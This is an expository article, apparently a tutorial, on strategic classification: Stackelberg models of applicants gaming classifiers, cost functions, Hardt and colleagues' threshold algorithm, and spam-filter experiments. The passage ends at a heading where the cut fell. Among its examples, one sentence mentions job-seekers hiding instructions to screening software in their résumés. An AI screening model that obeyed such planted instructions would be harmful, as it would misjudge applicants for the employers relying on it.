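# Training classifiers that withstand strategic manipulation when the manipulation model is known or partly known

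## The game between a classifier and the people it judges

Strategic classification is the part of machine learning that deals with people who change their data because a classifier will judge them by it. The classifier is a rule that takes a description of a person (the features, such as income, number of credit cards or exam marks) and returns one of two verdicts, accept or reject. Engineers train it by searching for the rule that best reproduces the correct answers (the labels) in a collection of past cases. This method relies on future cases resembling past ones. That assumption is unreliable when the verdict decides a loan, a job or a university place, because applicants who learn what the rule rewards can change their features to match.

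*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the model that most later work adopts. Its opening example is the number of books in a household, which correlates well with a child's success at school, so an admissions office might want to use it. But books are cheap, and parents who knew the rule could fill an attic with books nobody reads. *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (Lechner and Urner, 2022) adds the examples of people who join a gym to get better health insurance but never go, and students who sign up for rare clubs but skip the meetings. Another example is job-seekers who hide instructions to screening software in their résumés. In each case the features change, but the outcome the institution wanted to predict does not. Policymakers know this pattern as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a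 target.

Hardt and colleagues look for a classifier that stays accurate even when everyone knows its rule. They do not think keeping the rule secret is a robust defense, because rules leak, outsiders can often reconstruct them from the classifier's decisions, and regulation sometimes requires institutions to disclose them.

### The order of play

Take a bank that lends money. The game runs as follows.

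1. The bank gathers records of past borrowers. Each record pairs features x with a label y, which is +1 if the borrower repaid and −1 if not. None of these borrowers was reacting to the classifier that the bank is about to build.
2. The bank trains a classifier f and publishes it.
3. A new applicant with true features x studies f and decides which features x' to present. The change costs her c(x, x'), and c is the cost function.
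4. The bank applies f to x'. Its verdict is correct if f(x') equals y, the label that belongs to the applicant's original features.

Game theorists call a contest of this shape, where one side commits itself and the other replies, a Stackelberg game, after the economist who described markets with a leading firm in 1934. The applicant's reply depends on one more number, the gain u, which is the value to her of being accepted rather than rejected. Her best response is the presentation that leaves her with the most after costs:

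Δ(x; f) = the x' that maximises u · 1{f(x') = +1} − c(x, x')

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Many papers instead write the applicant's payoff as f(x') − c(x, x'). Moving from rejection to acceptance then gains the applicant 2 if the verdicts are +1 and −1, which is why a gain of 2 appears so often in the literature, and 1 if the verdicts are 1 and 0. The applicant's behaviour depends only on the size of the gain relative to the cost.

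Under this formula, an applicant whom f already accepts gains nothing by moving, so she stays where she is. A rejected applicant gets 0 by staying and u − c(x, x') by moving to an accepted point x', so she moves to the accepted point with the lowest cost if that cost is below u. If every accepted point costs more than u, she stays, because moving only partway to acceptance gains her nothing. The rule for breaking ties matters in proofs but seldom elsewhere. Hardt and colleagues have her stay when the lowest cost exactly equals u. Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, assume that she chooses the worst response for the learner whenever several are equally good for her.

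The bank's score is the strategic risk, a term that Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, use for the error rate after everyone has responded:

R(f) = the probability that f(Δ(x; f)) ≠ y

Strategic accuracy is 1 − R(f). The Stackelberg solution is the classifier with the smallest R(f) among those the bank is willing to consider.

Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from the classifier f appearing twice in that formula. Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) point out in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* that f determines both how applicants change their features and how those changed features are classified. In ordinary training the data stay fixed as the classifier varies, but here they change with it. A tiny change in f can abruptly alter the features an applicant chooses, or lead the applicant to give up changing them.

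It often helps to describe a published classifier as a rule applied to people's true features. Lechner and Urner call this rule, which maps x to f(Δ(x; f)), the effective hypothesis. The effective hypothesis should match the labels, because the bank in effect operates it rather than the rule it publishes.

All of this assumes that the bank cannot see x when it decides. If it could, any modification would be costly and have no effect, as Levanon and Rosenfeld note in a second paper, *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022).

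### One exam score

Suppose a college judges applicants by a single score. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and applicants above 5 are qualified. Each point an applicant adds to their score lowers their utility by 1 without making them more qualified, and admission raises their utility by 2. No applicant will therefore raise their score by more than 2 points. This limit is called the manipulation radius.

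A strategy-blind classifier, one trained as if nobody would change their features, learns the correct threshold of 5 from the old data. Every applicant between 3 and 5 can reach it for less than 2, so they all do. The college therefore admits everyone above 3, and a fifth of all applicants get in by mistake.

Suppose the college now publishes a threshold of 7. An applicant with a true score of 5.1 can reach it by adding 1.9 points through manipulation, and she comes out 0.1 ahead. An applicant with 4.9 would have to add 2.1, so she leaves her score alone. The college admits exactly the applicants with true scores above 5 and makes no errors.

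| Published threshold | True scores admitted | Applicants misjudged | Strategic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | above 3 | unqualified, between 3 and 5 | 20% |
| 6 | above 4 | unqualified, between 4 and 5 | 10% |
| 7 | above 5 | none | 0% |
| 8 | above 6 | qualified, between 5 and 6 | 10% |

Qualified applicants, not the college, bear the expense of the perfect result. Those between 5 and 7 would have been admitted under the lower threshold without spending anything. Now they spend an average of 1 to show that they are qualified, which works out to 0.4 per qualified applicant. The literature calls this figure the social burden.

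In both cases, the reported scores cluster at the threshold. With the threshold at 5, nobody reports a score between 3 and 5, and everyone who reports exactly 5 is unqualified, apart from the rare applicant who really scored 5. The college can't reject these applicants because it has committed to its rule, and if it announced a different rule, applicants would cluster at a different score. With the threshold at 7, everyone who reports exactly 7 is qualified.

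Raising the acceptance threshold is the right response to manipulation under fairly broad conditions. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) rank people by the probability that they are qualified given their features. They assume that moving down this ranking costs nothing and that moving up costs more the further a person moves. Without manipulation, the best rule accepts everyone whose probability is at least one half. They prove that when people can manipulate their features, the best threshold is one half or higher. This is because, after manipulation, a threshold below one half accepts everyone that a threshold of one half would, plus some people who are more likely to be unqualified than qualified. Accuracy rises as the threshold increases towards the Stackelberg solution, and falls beyond it.

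### What it costs to move

The exam example has one feature and a single cost for changing it. Real applications have many features, and researchers have settled on a few families of cost functions to model changes to them.

A cost function is separable if the cost of changing a person's features from x to x' can be written as c(x, x') = max{0, c₂(x') − c₁(x)}, where c₁ depends only on the old features and c₂ only on the new ones. In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function. For example, if both give the price of the books a family owns, a family that goes from 50 books to 100 pays for the 50 extra books. Hardt and colleagues introduced separable costs and found an efficient, nearly optimal learning algorithm for them.

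Norm-based costs grow with the distance between x and x'. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, write them as φ(‖x' − x‖), where the norm ‖·‖ measures length and φ never decreases. The usual choice is straight-line (ℓ2) distance. A weighted ℓ1 cost instead multiplies the size of each feature's change by that feature's weight and adds the results. The exam example fits both the separable and norm-based descriptions because no applicant wants to lower her score.

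The Mahalanobis cost, c(x, x') = √((x' − x)ᵀ M (x' − x)), is a norm-based cost weighted by a matrix M. The diagonal entries of M make some features more costly to change than others, and the off-diagonal entries allow for interactions, as when changing one feature lowers the cost of changing another. Chen and colleagues derive the best response to a linear classifier that accepts when w·x + b ≥ 0. The minimum cost for a rejected person to be accepted is |w·x + b| / √(wᵀM⁻¹w), and the person makes the change if this cost is no more than the gain from acceptance.

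Suppose the college adds an essay mark to the exam mark and an applicant is 2 points short. Raising either mark by a point takes 1 unit of effort, and her total effort is the square root of the sum of the squared efforts on each mark. She does best to raise each mark by 1, for a total effort of about 1.41. If essay points take twice as much effort as exam points, she raises the exam mark by 1.6 and the essay mark by 0.4, for a total of about 1.79. She gets in either way, but in the second case mostly through the exam. A learner trying to resist this manipulation should focus first on the feature that takes less effort to change.

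A manipulation graph records which manipulations are possible, but not their costs. Its points are feature vectors, and an arrow from x to x' means that a person with features x can present herself as x'. Lechner and Urner derive the arrows from a cost function, drawing one wherever the cost is no greater than the gain. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) takes the graph as given and assumes that a person moves to a reachable point that the classifier accepts, if there is one. Graphs suit discrete features, such as a diploma or a second bank account, for which distance has little meaning.

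### How much the learner knows

The college could pick 7 because it knew that the radius was 2. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work as typically assuming "known or partially known manipulation models". A manipulation model is the learner's account of what people gain, what changes cost them and how they choose. Because "partially known" can describe many different situations, we distinguish four grades of knowledge.

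In the first case, the learner can predict the response to any classifier exactly. Hardt and colleagues give their learner the whole cost function, and Levanon and Rosenfeld do the same in the basic version of their 2021 method. Without some such assumption, it is hard to compute the Stackelberg solution in one go. Dong, Roth and colleagues observe in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) that the earlier papers needed access to people's true features and a cost that was known and the same for everyone. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld object, with some reason, that assuming a known cost makes Goodhart's law much less of a problem. They show that when costs depend only on distance, a learner who can anticipate the responses loses nothing to gaming in the statistical sense, as happened at the threshold of 7.

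The second grade is knowledge up to parameters, where the learner knows the right formula but not all the numbers in it. The college might know that cost is proportional to points gained but not know the cost per point. For a radius r the correct threshold is 5 + r, and accuracy falls by 10 percentage points for each point of error in the threshold. If the college publishes 7 and applicants will climb only 1 point, it turns away everyone whose original score is between 5 and 6. *The Strategic Perceptron* (2020) studies a learner who faces ℓ2 or weighted ℓ1 costs without knowing how far they let people move.

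At the third grade, the learner knows only that the true response belongs to some family. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld call this family an uncertainty set, a collection of cost functions broad enough that the learner is confident it contains the true one. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (2024) uses a collection of manipulation graphs in the same way. If the college knows only that the radius lies between 1 and 3, a threshold of 7 guarantees an error of at most 10%, and no other threshold guarantees an error that low. This grade overlaps with the second, since an interval of possible radii is also a formula with one unknown number. But a family may include responses that no single formula describes, and the learner need not find out which response is the true one.

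Finally, the learner may have no usable description of the manipulation in advance and must deploy a classifier to see how people respond. Dong and colleagues study a learner who never observes true features or costs, only the altered features and the correct label after each deployment. This can be enough, as in the exam example, where a college that published a cutoff of 5 and then found no scores between 3 and 5 could infer from the gap that the radius is 2.

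The gap would be harder to interpret if the radius varied from person to person, as it does in *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (Shao, Blum and Montasser, 2023). Much then depends on what else the learner sees. A teacher who sets a take-home essay already knows the students' abilities from class, and later sees the essays, which they may have had help writing. A college that requires applicants to submit every attempt at an entrance test sees both the original and improved scores, but only after announcing its rule. Other learners see only the altered features, or neither the original nor the altered features. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) adds a lender who sees a customer's credit score but does not know which few changes would be easiest for that customer to make.

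Trial deployments are not always available, either. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld mention financial regulation, where changing the rules repeatedly may be too costly or impossible, and testing in education, where experimenting on pupils may be unethical. A learner in such a field has to rely on one of the other grades.

### What else the model takes for granted

The grades describe what the learner knows about people's responses. The model also depends on assumptions about the data and the people, which papers do not always discuss in detail.

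One assumption is that the training data are unmanipulated. Sundaram and colleagues state that manipulation happens only in the test phase, after training. This is reasonable for a bank's first automated rule but less so for its fifth, because by then the records come from people who were responding to the fourth. *The Strategic Perceptron* raises the same problem for learners that take cases one at a time, since they have no useful source of unmanipulated data.

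Another assumption is that people know the classifier and respond to it perfectly. In the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) traces the assumption of full knowledge to the Stackelberg tradition, in which the leader announces its strategy, and adds that real people seldom have such knowledge. Milli and colleagues concede that individuals are unlikely to play exact best responses in practice.

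The basic model also gives everyone the same costs and the same gain. Shao and colleagues object that students from poor families can less easily afford to retake an admissions test. With such differences, the college can no longer classify every applicant correctly. If half of the applicants at each score cannot raise it and the other half can raise it by 2 points, every threshold misclassifies at least 10% of applicants.

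Less obviously, the zero error in the table is possible only because qualified people manipulate too. Dong and colleagues consider this undesirable in spam filtering, where the optimal filter may be accurate only if honest senders also doctor their messages to get past it. They assume instead that only people with label −1 respond. Under that assumption, the exam threshold of 7 fails because qualified applicants between 5 and 7 don't manipulate, so the college rejects them. A threshold of 5 is no better, since unqualified applicants between 3 and 5 still manipulate to pass. Every threshold from 5 to 7 gives an error of 20%, and no other threshold does better.

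The last assumption is that labels do not change, so an applicant remains as qualified as she was whatever she does to her features. The literature calls such changes gaming and contrasts them with improvement. Chen and colleagues divide features into three kinds: those nobody can alter, such as age; those that alter a borrower's real chance of repaying when they change, such as education; and those that can change without affecting that chance, such as social media presence. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) calls the assumption of fixed labels "often too restrictive". In the exam example, if the only way to gain points were to study, and study worked, the applicants who climbed from 4 past the threshold of 5 would be qualified by the time they arrived. The strategy-blind rule would make no mistakes, and it would also have produced some better students.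 Methods that follow from the standard model assume gaming, but the college cannot tell from the scores alone whether applicants gamed the exam or improved.

### Why applicants are not attackers

Readers who know some machine learning may be reminded of adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. The two problems share much of their mathematics, and they differ in what the other side wants. Levanon and Rosenfeld make the difference plain in their 2022 paper by writing the two responses in the same form:

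strategic applicant: maximise u · 1{f(x') = +1} − c(x, x')

adversary: maximise u · 1{f(x') ≠ y} − c(x, x')

For an unqualified person, whose label y is −1, the two lines are equivalent. For a qualified person they are opposites: the adversary wants her rejected, while she and the learner both want her accepted. If she manipulates her way to acceptance, she is still classified correctly. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* therefore notes that strategic behaviour harms the learner only on people with negative labels.

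Early work on learning against opponents often used zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Hardt and colleagues thought these games were a poor fit for their problem because there are almost always cases where both sides should do well, such as when a good college admits a good student.

In the exam example, the best threshold makes no errors when applicants only want to get in. If they are replaced by attackers who profit from any error, with the same scores, cost and gain, no threshold has an error rate below 40%. At a threshold of 5, attackers raise unqualified people between 3 and 5 above the line and pull qualified people between 5 and 7 below it, which gives an error rate of 40%. At a threshold of 7, attackers can no longer get unqualified people in, but the college rejects qualified people between 5 and 7 and attackers pull those between 7 and 9 below the line,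 so the error rate is again 40%.

So treating applicants as enemies sacrifices accuracy unnecessarily. *Adversaries With Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) measured this loss in image recognition, on a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. An ordinary classifier labelled 93.1% of untouched pictures correctly, while one trained to withstand any attack labelled 79.8% correctly, a loss of 13.3 percentage points when nobody attacks. The second classifier scored 45.5% against an opponent who gained from every error, and averaged 69.9% against opponents who gained only from one particular wrong answer for each category. The experiment used pictures rather than loan applicants, but the argument carries over. A learner who knows what the other side wants doesn't need to defend against everything the other side could do.

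Sundaram and colleagues put both problems into one model by giving each person a number r, the value to that person of being labelled +1. The model is strategic classification if r is 1 for everybody, and the adversarial problem if r is 1 for the unqualified and −1 for the qualified. Other cases fall between these two. During the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, some people wanted the official rules to select them for a test, while others, who had no paid leave and feared losing their income, hoped not to be selected. A learner who doesn't know which label people want must guard against both motives. Ehrenberg and colleagues show that the task becomes adversarial training again if the learner guards against every possible motive.

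## Exact solutions when the manipulation cost is known

A learner who knows what every change costs can in principle predict the response to any classifier and publish the best one, but there are far too many classifiers to try one by one. Researchers have found one way to avoid this search for games in which both sides use squared losses, and another for separable costs.

### From spam filters to prediction games

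The earliest work concerned spam, because spammers rewrite their messages as soon as a filter begins to catch them. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues began with naive Bayes, a standard filter in which each word adds to or subtracts from a message's spam score. A spammer who knows these amounts looks for the lowest-cost changes that bring the score below the filter's threshold, and makes them if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. When a message arrives, the improved filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that a spammer would have turned into this one, and compares the total with the probability that an honest sender wrote it.

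They tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 harmless words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481 and the improved filter missed 93. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the improved filter missed 164.

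Hardt and colleagues class this as a zero-sum game, but it is not strictly one, since the spammer's manipulation cost is not a gain for the filter. The order of play matters more. The spammer responds to the old filter and never sees the new one. When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer keep adding words and the filter keep retraining in response to each other, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

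Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, made the learner commit first and let the senders see the filter. (A related paper, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, has both sides move at once.) Their Stackelberg prediction game is a bilevel programme, an optimisation problem with a second one inside it:

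choose weights w to minimise the learner's loss on the altered messages x'₁, …, x'ₙ,

where x'₁, …, x'ₙ minimise the senders' loss under w, plus ρ times the average of ½‖x'ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The last term is the manipulation cost. It grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the change quadruples the cost. The parameter ρ sets how much this cost matters to the senders.

Bilevel programmes are NP-hard even when every formula is linear, so computer scientists believe no fast algorithm can solve them all. With squared distance as the cost, each sender's best move is along w, from xᵢ to xᵢ + τᵢw. The single number τᵢ then describes the sender's whole response, and an equation for it replaces the inner problem. The resulting problem can still have several local minima, and standard solvers are guaranteed only to find one of them, which may not be the lowest.

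Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on 400 old emails at a time and tested them on later mail from four collections. Filters from the best version of their game did significantly better than a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. They had little advantage on the collection that covered the shortest period. This evidence is indirect because the spammers who wrote the later mail were responding to the filters in use at the time and had never encountered the ones being tested.

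### Fast solvers for squared losses

For one version of the game the solvers do find the best answer overall. In this version the learner predicts a number, such as the quality score of a wine, and each data provider wants the prediction to come out at some value z. The provider chooses x' to minimise (w·x' − z)² + γ‖x' − x‖², and the prediction after this response is

w·x' = (w·x + αz) / (1 + α), where α = ‖w‖²/γ

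This is a weighted average of the prediction from the true features and the one the provider wants. If α is ½, a wine whose true features predict a score of 5 but whose maker wants 8 gets 6. Larger weights w give the maker more influence over the score, so the learner has a reason to keep them small.

Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding showed in 2020 how to solve this game exactly by bisection search. Each step requires solving a semidefinite programme, a convex problem about matrices that is slow to solve, and a typical game needs about 30 steps. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, proved that a single semidefinite programme is enough, then reduced it to a second-order cone programme, which is faster to solve. With 1,000 cases and 2,000 features, bisection took 7,496 seconds and the cone programme took 0.37, which they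 reported as "20,000+ times faster". That figure leaves out 0.41 seconds spent preparing a matrix, and including it brings the speed-up to a little under 10,000 times.

When there are many features, the preparation takes most of the time. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) avoids it with a change of variables that turns the game into an ordinary least-squares problem whose solution must lie on a sphere of radius 1. The running time then grows roughly in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in the data. On one very sparse data set with 15,000 features, it fell from 142 seconds to 0.014 seconds.

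Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026) present the newest solver in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*. It alternates between solving a linear system, whose matrix it needs to factorise only once, and rescaling the answer to length 1. On sparse data with 15,000 cases and 30,000 features, it took 0.68 seconds, compared with 342 seconds for the cone programme and 1.35 seconds for Wang and colleagues' 2022 approach. With 90,000 cases, the 2022 approach was faster, taking 2.8 seconds while the new solver took 9.0.

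The game can now be solved quickly, but the predictor must be linear and the losses squared. Wei and colleagues leave other predictors and losses to future work. The learner must also know which prediction each provider wants. The game fits prices and scores better than yes-or-no decisions, because a college applicant gains nothing from a prediction slightly closer to acceptance if it is still a rejection.

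### Why a threshold is enough

Hardt and colleagues keep the accept-or-reject verdict and allow any classifier, but require the cost of changing features from x to x' to be separable, meaning that it has the form max{0, c₂(x') − c₁(x)}. Here c₂(x') can be read as the cost of presenting features x', and c₁(x) as the amount subtracted for the features an applicant already has. They also require every value of c₁ to occur as a value of c₂, which ensures that everyone has a zero-cost option. Squared distance is not separable, so their results and those of Brückner and Scheffer apply to different cost functions.

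Take any published classifier f, however complicated. Among all the points that f accepts, find the one with the lowest price c₂, and call that price s. A rejected applicant who wants to get in can do no better than to move to this point. Her credit c₁(x) is the same wherever she goes, so the cheapest destination for her is the cheapest destination for everybody. With a gain of 2, she moves if s − c₁(x) is less than 2. The people whom f accepts in the end are therefore

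all x with c₁(x) > s − 2

This line depends on f only through the number s. The rule that accepts every x' with c₂(x') ≥ s has the same lowest value of c₂ among its accepted points, so after manipulation it accepts the same people as f and has the same strategic accuracy. The learner can therefore consider only thresholds on c₂ without losing strategic accuracy, which reduces a search through all possible classifiers to a search for one number. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) points out that this holds whatever class of classifiers the learner started with.

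Linear costs make the argument easy to picture. Suppose that a college looks at an exam mark and an essay mark, that an extra exam point costs an applicant 1, and that an extra essay point costs ½. Give each applicant the cost-weighted score

exam mark + ½ × essay mark

The cost of a change is the rise in this score, or zero if the score doesn't rise. Two applicants with the same score can therefore reach any given set of marks at the same cost, even if their current marks differ. No published rule can admit one and reject the other, so the college may as well set a threshold on the score.

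### The algorithm on six applicants

The college has records of six past applicants, with cost-weighted scores of 3, 4, 6, 6.5, 7 and 9. Only those who scored 6, 6.5 and 9 turned out to be qualified.

1. For each past applicant, find the highest threshold she could still reach. With a gain of 2 this is her score plus 2, which gives 5, 6, 8, 8.5, 9 and 11. (If c₂ takes only certain values, use the highest one between c₁(x) and c₁(x) + 2.) Add an infinite threshold, which rejects everybody.
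2. For each of these candidates s, count the errors on the six records, on the understanding that everyone with a score of at least s − 2 will get in.
3. Choose the candidate with the fewest errors.
4. Publish the rule that accepts any presented score of at least that number.

Seven candidate thresholds are enough because the number of errors changes only when the threshold rises past the point where one of the six drops out.

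| Published threshold | True scores admitted | Applicants misjudged | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 and above | 3, 4, 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 and above | 4, 7 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 and above | 7 | 1 |
| 8.5 | 6.5 and above | 6, 7 | 2 |
| 9 | 7 and above | 6, 6.5, 7 | 3 |
| 11 | 9 and above | 6, 6.5 | 2 |
| infinite | nobody | 6, 6.5, 9 | 3 |

The college publishes a threshold of 8 and misjudges one of the six applicants. A learner that ignores manipulation would find that any threshold above 4 and up to 6 makes only one error on the old records. If it published 5, all six applicants would get in, three of them wrongly.

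In both the table and the algorithm, an applicant who is exactly 2 short can move. The proof avoids these ties by assuming that no cost equals exactly 2. Under the tie rule in Hardt and colleagues' model, a threshold of 8 excludes the applicant with 6, so the college should publish a number just below 8.

Every threshold above 6 and up to 8 makes the same single error. The algorithm returns 8 because its candidates are the highest thresholds that people can reach, but this choice gives qualified applicants the highest manipulation costs in the range. Their costs are 2, 1.5 and 0, an average of 1.17. A threshold of 6.1 would reduce the average to 0.03 with the same accuracy on the college's records. A threshold of 8 is also sensitive to errors in the estimated gain. If applicants will accept a cost of only 1.9, it excludes the qualified applicant who starts at 6. A college that cares about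 social burden, or doubts its estimate of the gain, should choose a lower threshold from the same range.

### What the guarantee covers

Six records are too few to trust, and the theorem says how many are enough. Let m be the number of records. Let H be the set of labellings the learner may want to predict, and let Rₘ(H) be its Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the members of H can fit purely random labels on m examples. If

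Rₘ(H) + 2√(ln(m + 1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm's strategic accuracy is within ε of the Stackelberg solution's. The comparison is with the best of all possible classifiers and not only the best threshold.

The first term makes the guarantee hold for every labelling in H at once, so a school can reuse the same records to predict, say, who will do well academically and later who will be good at basketball. The term is zero when there is a single fixed target. The remaining terms require about 400,000 records to get within 10 percentage points of the best accuracy with 95% confidence. That number comes mostly from loose constants in the proof, since placing one threshold is an easy statistical task. Sundaram and colleagues confirm that the task is easy by proving that, under separable costs, the strategic version of the VC dimension, a standard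 measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is, never exceeds 2.

The algorithm is fast even when the correct labels follow a pattern that no fast algorithm can learn. It only has to match the best accuracy that any published classifier could achieve after people respond, and every classifier is then equivalent to a threshold. The learner therefore doesn't need to reproduce the pattern, as it would in ordinary learning.

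Suppose that scores are whole numbers from 1 to 10, all equally common, and that applicants with odd scores are qualified while those with even scores are not. A strategy-blind learner could fit the old records perfectly. But whatever rule the college publishes, it ends up admitting everyone above some score, and any such cutoff classifies at most half of the ten scores correctly. The algorithm easily reaches this 50%. A result close to the optimum can therefore still be poor, because the guarantee does not cover how good the optimum is.

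The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same cost function. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* extends the method to a small number of groups with different separable costs. This extension requires a further assumption about those costs, which always holds when the groups have the same cost function.

### When the cost is not separable

Sometimes people can change their features in several ways and use whichever is cheapest. For example, a tutor might charge 1 per exam point and ½ per essay point, while an online course charges ½ per exam point and 1 per essay point. Each price list gives a separable cost, and an applicant pays the smaller of the two. Hardt and colleagues show that the college should then set one threshold for each price list and accept only applicants who meet both.

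The extended algorithm finds the best thresholds by trying every combination of candidates. With k price lists and m records, there are about mᵏ combinations, so 1,000 records give a million combinations when k is 2 and a billion when k is 3. The number of records required grows much more slowly with k.

Every cost function on a finite set of feature vectors X is the minimum of some collection of separable cost functions. However, the collection may need |X|² members, and the running time is exponential in the number of members. When the cost is a metric (a distance that is the same in both directions and that no detour can shorten), a smaller collection often approximates it closely. It is enough to choose representative points so that every point in X is near one of them, and to specify the costs of moving between representatives.

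Hardt and colleagues prove that finding the best strategic accuracy under an arbitrary metric is NP-hard, even for a learner who already knows everyone's correct label. They prove this by translating 3SAT, a logic puzzle, into a population of applicants. The puzzle is a list of m clauses of three terms each, such as "a or not-b or c", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the letters satisfies every clause.

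The translation uses only two distances. People will travel 1.5 for a gain of 2, and they won't travel 2.5. For a large number K, the population consists of

- a group of 2K qualified people for every pair of clauses;
- a group of K(m − 1 − 1/m) unqualified people for every term in every clause;
- one unqualified "gateway" person for every two terms that come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, within reach of both terms' groups and of the qualified group for that pair of clauses;
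- one enormous group of unqualified people, within reach of every qualified group.

The learner can't accept qualified people at their original positions, because the enormous group would move there too. She can instead accept a gateway, which admits one qualified group but also the two unqualified groups that belong to the gateway's terms. Admitting all the qualified groups adds K·m(m − 1) correct verdicts. If the gateways all draw on the same m terms, one from each clause, admitting the unqualified groups loses K·(m(m − 1) − 1) correct verdicts, leaving a net gain of K, less a small number for the gateways themselves. If the gateways draw on more than m terms, the result is a net loss.

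Since no gateway joins contradictory terms, all m terms can be true together, which satisfies every clause. So a classifier that does better than rejecting everybody exists exactly when the 3SAT formula can be satisfied, and a fast algorithm for computing the optimum would also solve 3SAT quickly.

The result rules out only fast algorithms that come within 1/|X|^η of the optimum, for any fixed η above zero, and this margin shrinks as the population grows. A fast algorithm that always came within one percentage point of the optimum would not contradict it. The proof also uses an artificial metric, and particular metrics such as straight-line distance may be easier. Hardt and colleagues suspect that the running time must be exponential in k, but they leave the question open.

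### The test on Brazilian spam

Hardt and colleagues tried the algorithm on 7,076 "tips", or short reviews of places, from the Brazilian social network Apontador. Half were spam. The researchers kept the 15 of 60 features that best separated spam from the rest and rescaled each to a standard deviation of 1.

They wrote a linear cost function by hand. It mainly represented the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message, rather than the expense of making the change. Removing links, phone numbers or email addresses had a weight of 1 per standard deviation, since an advertisement without contact details is of little use. Gaining followers also had a weight of 1, while adding words or capital letters had a weight of 0.1. They call the exact values "rather arbitrary".

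If spammers had really followed this cost, the comparison with an SVM would have been one-sided, so they gave their own algorithm a wrong cost on purpose. The simulated spammers responded according to

true cost = (1 − ε) × linear cost + ε × squared distance

with ε at 0.1 or 0.3. The algorithm assumed that the cost was purely linear, and random noise had altered its weights as well. In the main comparison the assumed weights pointed about 23 degrees away from the true ones. The experiment also varied how far spammers would go, from about half a standard deviation to three.

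The algorithm did better than the SVM once spammers gamed even a little, despite both errors in the cost. In a re-run by Levanon and Rosenfeld, a strategy-blind classifier's accuracy fell from 81% without gaming to about 54% with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The experiment supports the claim that the cost needn't be exactly right, but it can't show that the cost was roughly right for real spammers, because it simulated them with formulas.

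### Weights that come from the cost

In the college example, the published rule gives an exam point twice the weight of an essay point because its manipulation cost is twice as high. The applicants' records determine only the threshold, so the weights would be the same even if essay marks predicted success at college and exam marks were pure noise.

This is the right choice under the assumed cost. An applicant who scores 1 on the exam and 8 on the essay has the same cost-weighted score, 5, as one who scores 5 and 0. According to the formula, the first can therefore present herself as the second at zero cost. Any other relative weights would encourage every applicant to trade points on one component for points on the other.

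Real applicants can't exchange essay marks for exam marks. The formula allows such trades for free because it adds up all the changes before cutting the total off at zero, so a loss on one feature offsets a gain on another. Under the spam experiment's linear cost, a spammer could remove links at a cost of 1 and cancel that cost by losing one standard deviation of followers. Taken literally, a linear cost makes strategy-blind classifiers look worse than they would be in practice. The experiment's true cost included a squared-distance term that made these trades costly, which is one reason the comparison with the SVM was fairer than it would have been without that term.

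Hardt and colleagues also tested a compromise that treats an existing classifier as one more feature that is hard to fake. They mixed the SVM's weights into the cost weights in various proportions and ran the algorithm with each mixture. The mixtures were more accurate than the original method under a good range of conditions. When the weights come entirely from the SVM, the algorithm only moves the threshold, as the college in the one-score example did when it moved its threshold from 5 to 7. Mixing in the SVM's weights gives up the algorithm's guarantee, which holds only if the algorithm is given the cost people actually face.

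## How many examples robust learning needs

Hardt and colleagues' algorithm can learn from few examples because separable costs reduce every classifier to a threshold. Most costs don't allow this reduction. Without it, a learner who anticipates manipulation may need fewer examples than one who ignores it, the same number, or far more, and in some cases no number is enough.

The usual way to predict the number is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. A class of classifiers shatters a group of people if, for every way of splitting the group into accepted and rejected, some classifier in the class produces that split. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group the class can shatter. Thresholds on an exam score have dimension 1, because no threshold accepts the lower of two scores and rejects the higher. If the dimension is d, a learner who picks the classifier with the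 fewest errors on past records needs on the order of

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

records to come within ε of the best classifier in the class with probability 1 − δ. No other method can manage with substantially fewer.

### The class the learner really searches

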